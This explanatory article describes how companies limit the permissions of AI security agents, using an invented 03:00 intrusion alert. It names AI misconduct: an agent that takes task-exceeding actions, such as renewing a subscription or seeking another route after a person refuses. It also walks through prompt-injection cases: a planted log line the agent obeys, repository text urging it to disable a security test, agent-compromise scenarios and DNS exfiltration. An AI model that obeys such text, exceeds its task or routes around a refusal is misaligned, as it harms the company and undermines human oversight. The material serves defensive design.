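An agent that only reads can still leave data behind. Customers can start a GuardDuty investigation from a general-purpose AI assistant. InfoQ asks whose permissions the investigation ran under, whether the assistant now holds 90 days of security data, and how long anyone keeps the transcript. AWS's *Investigative agent processing* states that the November agent handles case metadata in AWS's worldwide computing pool but doesn't keep it there afterwards. GuardDuty stores its data in the customer's chosen region,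 though it may process the data elsewhere. These assurances answer InfoQ's questions only in part, because they cover AWS's own systems and not a transcript on an employee's laptop.

### Three kinds of extra monitoring

The simplest kind of extra monitoring is more detailed logging. A web server usually records which address requested which page and when. It might also be set to record what visitors type into forms, or each program that starts and every file that program opens. These logs can show what an intruder does from then on, but not earlier activity that went unrecorded.

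NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* warns that turning on extra logging after an incident has begun may alter evidence and alert the attacker, so the agent should take the snapshot first. It should also send the new logs to another machine, because on the server they might fill the disk and the intruder could edit them.

Larger logs cost more to store and search, and most of what they record will be irrelevant. NIST gives the example of a firewall log that collects millions of records in a day, only five of which relate to the event. Sensitive data in the logs can be a bigger problem than the cost. A well-built website stores passwords only in scrambled form, but a detailed log of its login page may contain them in plain text, so a leak of the log can do more harm than a leak of the customer database.

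In the second kind, the network copies the traffic entering and leaving the server and sends the copy to a collecting machine. An intruder who controls the server can't edit that copy and may not know it exists. If the traffic is encrypted, the copy may show only who communicated with whom, when, and how much they sent. If the company copies the traffic after decryption, it gets everything the customers typed, including payment details.

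A server that sends and receives an average of 100 megabits a second produces about 45 gigabytes of copied traffic an hour, or just over a terabyte a day. In a cloud, the copy may also use part of the server's own network capacity, which could slow down a busy shop.

The third kind is an endpoint sensor, a program on a server or laptop that records what other programs do. It is probably the best source of evidence about the 03:00 alert, since it can identify the program that contacted the malicious address. It uses some of the machine's processing power, and it usually needs extensive privileges, which make it attractive to attackers. A sensor installed during the incident will have missed the break-in. In Wiz's demonstration, the sensor was already installed, so it could capture a password-stealing script that existed only in memory.

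### Privacy and the monitoring of staff

These tools mostly record customers when they run on a web server, but on an employee's laptop they can record a whole working day, including a message to a doctor or a trade union. NIST singles out keystroke monitoring, which records everything a person types and can violate privacy unless the organisation has warned users through its policies and a login notice. NIST advises organisations to discuss their authority for this monitoring with lawyers beforehand. Most organisations use it only to investigate a suspected incident.

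Brezinski and Killalea add two limits. Investigators shouldn't collect from places they don't normally have reason to open, such as personal files, unless they have sufficient signs of a real incident. An investigation also shouldn't give anyone access to information they couldn't ordinarily see. An agent could easily break the second rule by posting a summary of an employee's activity in a chat channel that the whole team reads.

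In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both customers and staff. It allows companies to process personal data for network security, but only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate. The company may collect no more than the purpose requires, must delete the data when the purpose ends, and generally has to tell people about the processing. If monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, the company must assess its impact before starting. The company can't do this properly during an overnight incident, so the assessment has to be part of the original decision to grant permission.

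Human rights law also applies. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an employee whose employer read his private messages on a work account and then dismissed him. The court found a violation of his right to private life, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring beforehand. A company that wants its agent to turn on laptop monitoring should therefore tell staff in advance that this can happen, and in what circumstances.

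These limits conflict with some forensic advice. Brezinski and Killalea recommend collecting too much rather than too little when in doubt, while the GDPR requires the minimum. The conflict is sharpest for disk copies, because a snapshot includes everything on the disk and the company can't recover the disk's 03:00 state later. It can reasonably copy the whole disk but restrict who opens the copy and for what purpose. For monitoring, the company can start with one server and one type of record, then expand if the evidence justifies it.

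### Six temporary resources from one alert

Suppose the head of security has extended the agent's permission beyond the disk to include taking a memory image and copying traffic. The company needs only two snapshots, one fewer than in AWS's workflow, because it arranged in advance for the forensic account to read the server's encrypted disk directly. By 03:30 the agent has created six temporary resources.

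| Resource | Permission needed | Risk while it exists | What remains if nobody removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk snapshot in the server's account | Take a snapshot of this server's disk | It contains customer records, in an account the intruder may have entered | A full copy of the disk and a storage charge |
| Disk snapshot in the forensic account | Read the first snapshot, decrypt it and encrypt the copy with a new key | Anyone who can open evidence in this account can read the same records | A second full copy, even if someone deletes the first |
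| Memory image | Run a collection program on the server and write to the evidence store | It may contain passwords and keys in readable form | A file of secrets that work until the company changes them |
| Analysis machine | Start one machine of a fixed size in the network without internet access | It may hold live malicious software | A machine that runs up charges and misses security updates |
| Temporary role | Attach one named role to this server | Any program on the server can use it, including the intruder's | Extra rights for the next intruder |
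| Traffic-copying session | Copy traffic from this server to one collector | It captures customers' data and uses network capacity | A store that grows by up to a terabyte a day |

The temporary role is arguably the most dangerous item, because the agent attaches it to a machine that an intruder may control. Kauffman and Jakubowski's version lets the server list and read files in AWS's storage service. If the company grants that access to all its files, the intruder can read them too. A safer role would cover only the store with the collection tools and the one that receives the memory image. An AWS server can also hold only one role at a time, so attaching the new one may break a website that depends on the old one. The head of security could reasonably allow disk snapshots on every server but memory images only on servers where staff have tested switching roles.

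The analysis machine probably costs the most at first. AWS's *Automated Forensics Orchestrator for Amazon EC2 and EKS*, another fixed workflow, has an estimated running cost of about $235 a month, including $142 for one analysis machine that runs 12 hours a day. If nobody switched that machine off, it would cost roughly twice as much. These amounts are small for a company, so they are easy to overlook on the bill.

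To examine the disk, the analysis machine also needs a working disk made from the second snapshot. The working disk isn't in the table, and an agent could easily leave it off its own list too. In AWS's disk-collection workflow, the temporary machine shuts itself down when the copying ends, but the snapshots and the working disk stay until someone deletes them by hand.

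## How an agent's permissions are limited

The invented company's agent can create half a dozen temporary resources from one alert, and the head of security wants to be sure that it can't do much else. The easiest way to limit the agent is to give it a written instruction. Most agents start each job with a system prompt, a text in which the operator describes the work and its rules. The head of security could add the line "Never start a machine outside the forensics account."

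### Why an instruction is not a limit

The model will usually follow a limit written in its prompt, but nothing forces it to, and an instruction planted in the web server's logs may override it. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. Their example is an agent told to show each user only the records that user may see. They would have the company's access system filter the records before the model receives them, because the model can't reveal records it hasn't received.

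Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes framework is designed for the worst case, as David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends. Every limit must hold even when an attacker fully controls which tools the agent chooses and the values it gives them. These limits also help when there is no attacker, since a model can misread a log or get stuck in a loop on its own.

Models are becoming more resistant to prompt injection, as Podala Narasimha accepts, but external limits keep working when a company replaces one model with another. Instructions still help an agent plan sensibly and ask for help. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies published in August, treats instructions in much the same way. In one example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and text in the code repository tells the agent to install an unapproved component and disable a security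 test. Rules on the repository should block both changes even if the agent attempts them. The agent may still waste time or propose a harmful fix, but it can't put the fix into use.

### An identity, and a credential for one task

When an agent makes a request, the system first checks its identity, which is the account it signs in with. If an agent uses an employee's account, or several agents share a password, the records can't show who deleted a file, and the company can't shut out one agent without shutting out the others. Microsoft (2026) recommends a separate identity for each agent, with a written purpose and a named owner. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners also recommend a register of approved agents. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is missing from the register, and staff should regularly compare the register with the agents that are running.

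Agents with separate identities can still share credentials. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for agent identities, a "blueprint" holds the credentials, while the identities created from it hold the permissions. Compass Security (2026) points out that someone who steals a blueprint's credentials may affect every agent identity associated with it. Microsoft limits the damage by withholding some sweeping permissions from agents, such as full control of all user accounts, and says that even an administrator can't grant them.

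An identity may last for years, but the agent needs access to a suspect disk for perhaps an hour. OpenAI describes a way to connect the two:

1. A person or a system requests some work. The company's software creates a task token, a digital pass tied to the agent and to whoever started the task, which can also record the task's purpose and scope.
2. When the agent needs a particular system, its software exchanges the token for a narrower credential. This works briefly, and only for that system and action.
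3. The system checks the credential and decides whether to allow the action.

The company can therefore refuse a request at the exchange, before the agent reaches the disk. Under an existing standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, the new credential can identify both the requester and the agent, so the receiving system can check the rights of both. The model doesn't need to see the credential. In Podala Narasimha's design, the tools hold the passwords and use them for the agent, so an injected instruction can't make the agent reveal them.

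Microsoft advises against creating a new identity for every task. Most organisations keep the identity stable and grant the extra rights on a lease, which expires after a fixed time unless someone renews it. With a 15-minute lease, a thief who steals the credential after five minutes has ten minutes to use it. But copying a large disk may take longer than 15 minutes, and a lease that expires partway through could leave an incomplete copy. The company should time its normal jobs before choosing the lease length.

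Leases matter most when something has gone wrong. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent may not cancel the credentials it has already received, and that cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Staff therefore have to stop the agent and cancel its credentials, and any credential they overlook keeps working until its lease expires.

### A gateway and the platform's own rules

Next, the request reaches a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. The gateway passes on the details, including the agent, the requester, the tool and the values the agent would use, to a policy engine, software that compares requests with written rules. Podala Narasimha's sample policy lets an agent read logs within its own area and propose changes in approved code repositories. The gateway refuses anything that no rule allows.

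Rittenhouse and Johnson call this refusal by default the most critical pattern in agent security. It works from the first day, whereas they recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the software that detects unusual behaviour.

The gateway has to check every request because an earlier approval may no longer apply. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company grants a customer support agent broad access at start-up and never rechecks it. An attacker takes over the agent's scheduling component, uses the old approvals to reach customers' accounts, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

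Tools can change after approval too. The model reads each tool's description to learn how to use it, so whoever runs the tool could later add a hidden instruction to the description. Podala Narasimha's gateway stores a digital fingerprint of the approved description and blocks the tool if the description no longer matches it.

An agent with a stolen credential might bypass the gateway and send commands straight to the platform, the system that runs the company's machines. The platform therefore needs its own access rules, which determine what operations an account may perform, on which kinds of resource and in which area. Podala Narasimha's rules completely withhold several permissions, including reading stored secrets, creating new login tokens and changing the access rules, because an agent could use each of them directly to gain more power.

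Access rules are too coarse for some purposes. They can let an agent change how many copies of a program are running, but can't forbid it to choose zero. Kubernetes has admission rules for this, which examine the content of a request before it takes effect. Podala Narasimha gives an example with three prohibitions for agents:

- changing anything in the areas that hold the agents or the platform's control software;
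- deleting a running application;
- reducing an application to zero copies.

If the platform can't evaluate the rule, it rejects the request.

The gateway and the platform deliberately check some of the same things, because the gateway has more information about the task and the platform's rules are harder to bypass. However, the sample admission rule applies only to accounts in the agents' own area. In the paper's full design, the tools send the commands from accounts in a different area. Podala Narasimha's list of components calls for rules that cover both areas, but an engineer who copied only the sample would leave the tools' commands unchecked.

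### Limits on the network, rate and spending

An agent with the right permissions can still send data to the wrong place. Podala Narasimha blocks all network traffic to and from the agent except connections to DNS, the gateway and the language model.

An agent's permissions are limited because serious harm usually requires three things together: untrusted text, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate with the outside or change something. The developer Simon Willison popularised this observation, and Meta turned it into a rule for agents. A security agent can't avoid untrusted text, and it can't avoid sensitive data if the suspect disk holds customer records. The company therefore has to restrict what the agent can send and change, or divide the work.

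In Podala Narasimha's design, one agent reads the logs but can't act, and a second plans the actions from a structured summary without seeing the raw text. The summary could still contain a false conclusion that the attacker wanted. AWS's forensic design similarly separates collecting evidence from analysing it.

The network limits also have gaps. If an outside company runs the language model, everything the agent reads may go to that company by design. The paper's sample rule also allows lookups of any domain name, and an intruder can hide data in a name. For example, an intruder who owns a domain can put a card number in a name under that domain, and looking up the name sends the number to the intruder's name server.

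The last limits are caps, which stop an agent from repeating a permitted action too often. Podala Narasimha gives each agent and session a budget for tool calls, changes within a period, text processed by the model, and money. He considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice, because they need no attacker. For example, an agent might keep restarting a program that is failing because of a broken database, which makes the outage worse. A cap on changes to any one program stops this after a few attempts. The joint Five Eyes guidance also recommends interrupting tasks that run too long.

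A cap for each case isn't enough, because an attacker who sets off 100 alerts would get 100 budgets. The company also needs a cap on the night's total. An attacker can use that up with false alerts before starting the real attack, so reaching it should wake the analyst. For machines, capping their number and size is safer than capping dollars alone, since cloud bills often lag behind use by hours.

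### Four limits at once

A request has to pass several tests of authority on its way through these controls. The result is an intersection, meaning that the agent may do only what every test allows:

effective permission = R ∩ A ∩ T ∩ O

An agent may take an action only if the requester may take it, the agent's own permissions allow it, the task needs it, and organisation-wide policy allows it.

Including the requester's permissions in the intersection prevents people from using an agent to do what they aren't allowed to do themselves. For example, the malicious insider who had an updating agent delete the firewall logs is outside the privileged IT group and presumably couldn't delete them directly, so the intersection would not include the deletion.

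An agent's task limits what it may do, even when everyone involved has the authority to do more. In its guide, OpenAI writes that "a runtime credential is not task authority" and describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew the subscription so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be within its payment limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

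T is probably the hardest of the four to write down. If the agent decides what the task needs, an injected instruction can expand both the task and the agent's permissions. A person or a fixed template should therefore define T beforehand, which is fairly easy for a common type of alert but much harder for an open-ended request such as "find out what happened".

### When an alert starts the work

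When the agent acts at 03:00, no person has requested the action, so the company has to decide whose rights count as R. It could name the analyst on call, but the record would then falsely show that the analyst made the request, and an analyst's rights are much wider than this task needs. It could name the agent itself, but R and A would then be identical, and checking both would add nothing to checking one.

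In Podala Narasimha's walk-through of an alert, the alert carries a service identity, an account that belongs to software. The invented company can likewise treat its monitoring system as the requester. That system's only right is to request a standard investigation of a server it monitors. The head of security granted this right weeks ago and is responsible for it, but the agent doesn't inherit the head of security's own powers.

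With the monitoring system as requester, each of the four limits blocks something different:

| Action | R: requester | A: agent | T: task | O: organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the suspect server's disk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Take that server offline | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Copy that server's memory | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Copy the payroll server's disk | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
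| Start an analysis machine with internet access | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The agent's account can take the server offline because the agent sometimes needs to do so with an analyst's approval. An alert from the monitoring system doesn't authorize this, so the agent has to wake an analyst to get approval.

Attackers can cause alerts, so an alert must not be able to widen the agent's task. The monitoring system should take the server's name from its own records, and the agent's software should treat any other text in the alert as evidence. If the analyst later asks the agent to check other servers, that request starts a new task, with the analyst as the requester.

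Microsoft finds that teams consistently fail to decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's authority or a mixture of the two. The question then comes up during an incident, when the logs may show which tool ran but not who authorised it.

### A policy for the 03:00 alert

The head of security can now write the permission down as a policy. This policy applies when the monitoring system reports that a server is contacting a known malicious address. The agent may do only what the policy allows.

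1. The agent may work on the case for four hours, and only on the server in the alert.
2. It may search that server's logs and turn on extra logging there.
3. It may take one snapshot of the server's disk and copy it to the forensics account.
4. It may create machines only in the forensics account, in the network without internet access. Each case may have one machine, with the standard size and the standard role.
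5. Everything it creates must have labels giving an owner, a case number and an expiry time from the moment of creation.
6. It may read the copies of the suspect disk but may not alter them.
7. It may never change its own permissions or those of any other account. It may never change the labels after creation, and it may never edit, delete or reduce a log.
8. It may make at most 20 changes and spend at most $25 on one case. After five cases in one night, it must wake the analyst before starting another.

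Some of these rules stop an agent from getting around its limits indirectly. An agent that can't change its own permissions might start a machine with a more powerful role and use that machine's permissions, so the policy fixes the machine's role. Other software removes the machine at the time set by its expiry label, so an agent that could edit the label could keep the machine forever. The policy doesn't cover deletion, which needs its own conditions.

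The ban on changing permissions follows the joint guidance, in which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want companies to stop agents from modifying their own privileges. Whenever an agent delegates, they also want an expiry timer and a record of who granted what to whom. If the company later lets this agent start a helper to search the disk, the helper should get no more rights than the agent has and lose them no later than the agent does. The guidance also recommends keeping agents where they can't write to the logs.

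At 03:04 the agent asks for an analysis machine. The company's software confirms the agent's identity and finds it on the register. It exchanges the task token for a 15-minute credential that can only start a machine in the forensics account. The gateway then confirms that the account, network, size and role in the request are right, that all three labels are present, and that the case has no other machine. The platform checks the account's rights and the labels again and starts the machine, which expires at 07:00.

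At 03:15 the agent reads a line in the web server's log, where the intruder has written that the forensic network has failed and that investigators should start a machine with internet access in the web server's own account. The agent treats the line as an instruction and sends the request. The exchange doesn't issue a credential, because the task doesn't include starting machines in that account. If someone had configured the exchange too loosely, the gateway would reject the request because of the account and the network. If the agent had a stolen credential and bypassed the gateway, the platform's rules would reject the machine.

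Podala Narasimha regards a sudden rise in refused requests as a strong sign that someone is trying to inject instructions, so the monitoring system should raise a new alert when it happens.

He argues that an attack through a log line would have to defeat three independent controls in his design. He has not measured this, but he proposes an experiment that would hide instructions in logs, tickets and tool descriptions. It would count successful attacks with no controls, with only prompt-level defences, with each layer alone and with all layers together.

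Testing whether the layers fail independently is as important as testing how strong each one is. Suppose each of three controls lets through one bad request in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one in a thousand gets past all three, but if an engineer has copied the same mistake into every control, as many as one in ten could.

### Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions

*Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, an October 2026 post by Microsoft vice-president Nadim Abdo, announced tools for containing the risk from agents. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*, Abdo argues that a model should not be its own security authority, and that the controls must be where the model can't bypass or tamper with them.

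One of the tools, Dynamic Permissions, comes close to calculating the intersection automatically. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray*, an agent receives only the authority that an approved task needs, and only while the task needs it. Organisation-wide policies apply throughout, and the agent can't obtain authority that its user lacks. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* adds that the agent starts with no standing permission. The employee's own access stays the same.

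Other tools in the announcement reassess the agent's risk while it works and restrict its access when the risk rises. If an agent that processes expenses reads a suspicious instruction and attempts something unrelated, the system could stop it from approving expenses but still let it review them. At higher levels of risk, the system could isolate or stop the agent.

This approach fits office work better than the 03:00 case. Dynamic Permissions limits an agent to its user's authority, so when an alert starts the work, the company still has to decide whose authority applies. Security agents also routinely read suspicious instructions. If these raised the risk score sharply, the agent might be cut off in the middle of a real investigation, and an intruder could plant more of them to make that happen.

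The score also depends partly on a judgement about whether the agent's actions seem to drift from what the user or organisation intended. OpenAI sees value in "guardian" agents that assess other agents' requests, but insists that advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. A risk score can reasonably narrow what the eight rules allow when risk is high, but it shouldn't be able to widen it.

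### What can still go wrong

Many failures begin with a role that is too broad. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent permission to read everything because that is quick. Later, to let the agent fix the problems it finds, the team adds broad permission to make changes and never reconsiders the role. Other teams grant an administrator's role to get a trial working, then leave it in place. Even when each permission looks harmless by itself, an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and a code repository can combine information from all of them, although nobody approved the combination.

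The joint Five Eyes guidance describes a scenario in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

Permissions can also become inappropriate over time. Microsoft says that temporary access with no expiry becomes permanent in practice. Even if nobody changes a setting, a permission can come to allow more than was intended. If the company later moves its payroll system onto the old web server, a standing permission to copy that server's disk would let the agent copy everyone's salary records. Microsoft recommends regular access reviews and a fresh approval whenever a workflow changes materially. It also recommends rehearsing the removal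 of an agent's access, so that staff know it works before they need it.

The hardest failure to prevent is the misuse of a permitted tool. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that a policy can forbid values known to be harmful but can't determine whether a permitted action is wise. An agent influenced by an attacker can also write a misleading summary without exceeding its permissions, and the company then depends on how carefully someone reviews it.

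At the invented company, the intruder could have used the planted log line to make a more modest false claim, that the malicious address belonged to the company's new payment provider. The agent could then have copied the right disk, started one properly labelled machine, kept within its budget and reported a false alarm. It would have obeyed all eight rules without waking the analyst, and the intruder would still have been on the server in the morning.

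## When the agent must stop and ask

At 03:20 the agent at the invented company finds from the extra logging that the program contacting the malicious address is also reading the customer database, which is worse than the original alert. The agent must ask to take the server offline, because only a person may decide that.

### One request, step by step

1. The gateway holds the command. The server stays online, and the agent can go on reading logs while it waits.
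2. The company's software calls the analyst on duty. It calls one named person, because in a shared chat channel everyone can assume that someone else is dealing with it.
3. The analyst reads the request. In Podala Narasimha's design, it shows who or what started the work, the agent's reason, the exact values in the command and a preview of the change. Vallabhaneni and colleagues would attach the results of their simulated trial and the script for undoing the action.
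4. The analyst approves or refuses.
5. The gateway passes on an approved command, which uses up the approval.

Podala Narasimha ties each approval to a hash, a short code calculated from the tool's name and the values in the command. A different server name gives a different code, so approval to isolate one web server doesn't work for another. The approval also expires. An analyst who approves isolating the suspect server at 03:25 hasn't agreed to isolate it at 04:00, when it might be the only one still taking orders.

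*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents look for another path when a person denies them permission. That helps if the agent can do the job without a sensitive file, but not if the person objected to the aim as well as the command. Suppose the analyst refuses to let the agent isolate the server because the shop must stay open. The agent might then propose stopping the web program, which would also close the shop. The analyst should be able to refuse an effect, such as closing the shop, and the gateway should then block every command known to have that effect until the case ends.

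### What the request should contain

The analyst needs to know what a command will do as well as its exact text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run an installation script. The request looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

Sometimes an action is dangerous because of earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent later asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

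They gave 80 volunteers one of four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The values, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
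| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference between the last two screens runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests.

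The facts on the screen have to come from a source other than the agent, or an agent misled by a planted log line will pass the false information on to the analyst. Hossain and colleagues use a separate monitor that records what the agent's tools did and never reads the agent's own account. They also tested using the monitor to block actions, which for one agent cut the unsafe effects carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

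### If nobody answers

If the analyst doesn't answer a request for approval, the simplest response is to treat silence as a refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes something similar for unattended sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. If the automated reviewer blocks too many actions, the session ends because there is nobody to ask. Treating silence as a refusal works well for deletions, which can wait until the analyst replies, but it lets a theft of customer data continue.

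While it waits for an answer, the agent could limit the damage with a smaller, reversible action, such as blocking only the suspicious address. The head of security must have authorised that action beforehand, because otherwise the agent would gain new powers whenever a request went unanswered. The block should also have a lease, so that it expires unless it is renewed.

The third option is to call a deputy, which keeps the decision with a person but takes longer. If the analyst and the deputy each answer within ten minutes 80% of the time, calling them one after the other gets an answer within 20 minutes 96% of the time. These figures are invented and assume that the two people miss calls independently, which would not be true if the paging service were down. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to test their fallback and escalation arrangements for when AI tools fail.

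The company can combine all three. At 03:20 the agent blocks the address and the software calls the analyst, then the deputy at 03:30 and the head of security at 03:40. The server stays online until one of them approves the isolation. If the analyst wakes at 05:00 and approves the old request, nothing happens, and the agent has to submit a new one with current evidence.

### Emergency access

Sometimes the approval system fails, for example because the gateway is down or the intruder controls the login service that analysts use. For these cases, many companies keep a "break-glass" account with broad powers that works outside the normal approval route. ITIL similarly has a separate procedure for emergency changes.

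Only people should be able to use the emergency account, since an attacker could fake an emergency to trick the agent into opening it. At the invented company, opening the account immediately alerts the head of security, and access ends after an hour. A separate system, which the account can't alter, records every command. Staff change the password afterwards.

Someone who didn't use the account reviews the case on the next working day. The reviewer checks whether the normal route was unavailable, what the user changed, and whether any changes are still in place. If staff open the account every month, the normal route is probably too slow and people are avoiding it. The company should then fix the rota or authorise a suitable small action in advance.

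Staff may also need to stop the agent quickly. Podala Narasimha recommends a single, rehearsed action that cancels the agent's identity, shuts it down, cuts its network access and ends its gateway sessions. Vallabhaneni and colleagues' version returns the whole system to rule-based monitoring in under a minute. Whoever is on duty should be able to stop the agent without approval, because stopping one that is working properly usually only delays an investigation.

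### When standing permission ends during a case

A circuit breaker is a rule that withdraws standing permission when a case shows signs of going wrong. The invented company uses five triggers:

- the gateway refuses three requests in a row, or 20 in one case;
- the agent fails three times to repair the same thing;
- the case reaches its $25 spending cap;
- the investigation leads to a type of system that the permission didn't anticipate, such as a database server;
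- the evidence conflicts.

The numbers in the first trigger come from Claude Code. In a test on 10,000 actions by Anthropic's own staff, its automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If such mistakes were independent, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million tries, and it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 wrongful blocks. In practice, an agent may retry the same harmless command after it is blocked, and those retries can also set off the trigger.

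Podala Narasimha would also stop an agent when a change doesn't improve the signal that started the case. For example, the agent might block one malicious address after another while the malware keeps connecting to new ones. The company's monitoring, not the agent, should determine whether the signal has improved.

Conflicting evidence is harder to turn into a rule. Vallabhaneni and colleagues require support from at least two sources before their system reaches a verdict. They also hand the case to a person when the system's choice of next step has high entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability across the options:

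H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With five options, the entropy H is 2.32 bits if all are equally likely and 0.32 bits if one has a probability of 96% and the others 1% each. A system can still be confidently wrong, so low entropy doesn't mean that the evidence is consistent. The company therefore also needs plain rules. For example, the agent should stop and ask if the endpoint sensor flags a program as malicious but the change records list it as tonight's approved update.

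When a breaker trips, the agent can still read but can't make further changes. Existing containment stays in place, since undoing it might release the intruder. Only a person can reset the breaker. The breaker also pages the analyst, because otherwise an attacker could stop the agent from acting, without anyone noticing, by planting text that provokes refusals and trips the breaker.

### Expiry and renewal

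The permission that the head of security granted weeks ago also needs an end date. The Security Autonomy Matrix sets one for every level of autonomy. If the accountable person hasn't renewed a level above 2 by that date, the agent returns to level 2, where a person approves each action.

If permission to copy disks expires on a Sunday, the agent can still propose a copy that night, but it has to wake the analyst to approve it. The rule also covers reading, so if permission to search logs expires, the agent could have to call the analyst dozens of times. The company should warn the head of security a month before a permission expires and avoid having every permission expire on the same day.

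Before renewing a permission, the head of security should look at how often the agent used it, how many of those actions staff reversed, and which breakers tripped. A short record is weak evidence, because even after 50 disk copies without a mistake, the true error rate could be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the agent gets a new AI model, the head of security should review the permission before it expires, since the record covers only the old model.

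Raising an agent's autonomy level requires a documented record, explicit limits, a business reason and the accountable person's approval, which is more than renewing it requires. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a similar progression with an assistant called CyberAlly. Analysts began by checking all its suggestions by hand, and the study concludes that autonomy should adapt to the AI's reliability.

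### How carefully people approve

Asking for permission is only a safeguard if people read the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making automated review the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects.

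Reviewers' habits also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. However, the AI-written code may have improved, and the study didn't measure its quality directly.

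Evidence on SOC analysts is thinner. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in a university's SOC, where the researchers built an AI assistant that gathers evidence and drafts reports. Analysts, most of them students, reused its output in over 90% of the cases where they used it. They used the assistant more when they could easily check its work, for instance through screenshots of each lookup. But the researchers didn't plant errors, so the 90% could reflect good reports, weak checking or both. The assistant was also read-only, so a bad report could not take a server offline.

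The coding figures probably overstate the problem for analysts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of automation bias, or excessive trust in automated output, when experts did tasks from their jobs. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7% of 560 assessments. Time pressure made their errors larger but not more frequent. Military cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) followed wrong advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public.

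But the medical experts had already made their own estimates, whereas an analyst woken at 03:20 starts with the agent's version of events. Refusing may also take more work than approving, because an analyst who refuses has to investigate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort.

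### Keeping approval from becoming a formality

If people approve almost everything, asking them more often may add delay without adding safety. The agent could instead ask less often and ask better questions, such as whether an analyst approves a short plan as a whole. The gateway would then apply that approval only to the exact commands listed in the plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. This doesn't prove that they catch more dangers when reviewing plans, because they may reject many plans as a matter of taste.

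Fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved or rejected each action, while others first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for types of action. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. If an organisation is sure it never wants an action, it should forbid it instead of relying on an analyst to refuse it.

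Spot checks are another remedy. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. A second person could also recheck a random sample of approvals. If an analyst wrongly approves five requests in a quarter and the company rechecks one approval in ten, it has only a 41% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes, so it should recheck every approval with a large blast radius. These checks come too late to prevent the first mistake, but they show whether approval is working. The company could also test reviewers with a request that looks dangerous but does nothing if approved, as in Anthropic's experiment.

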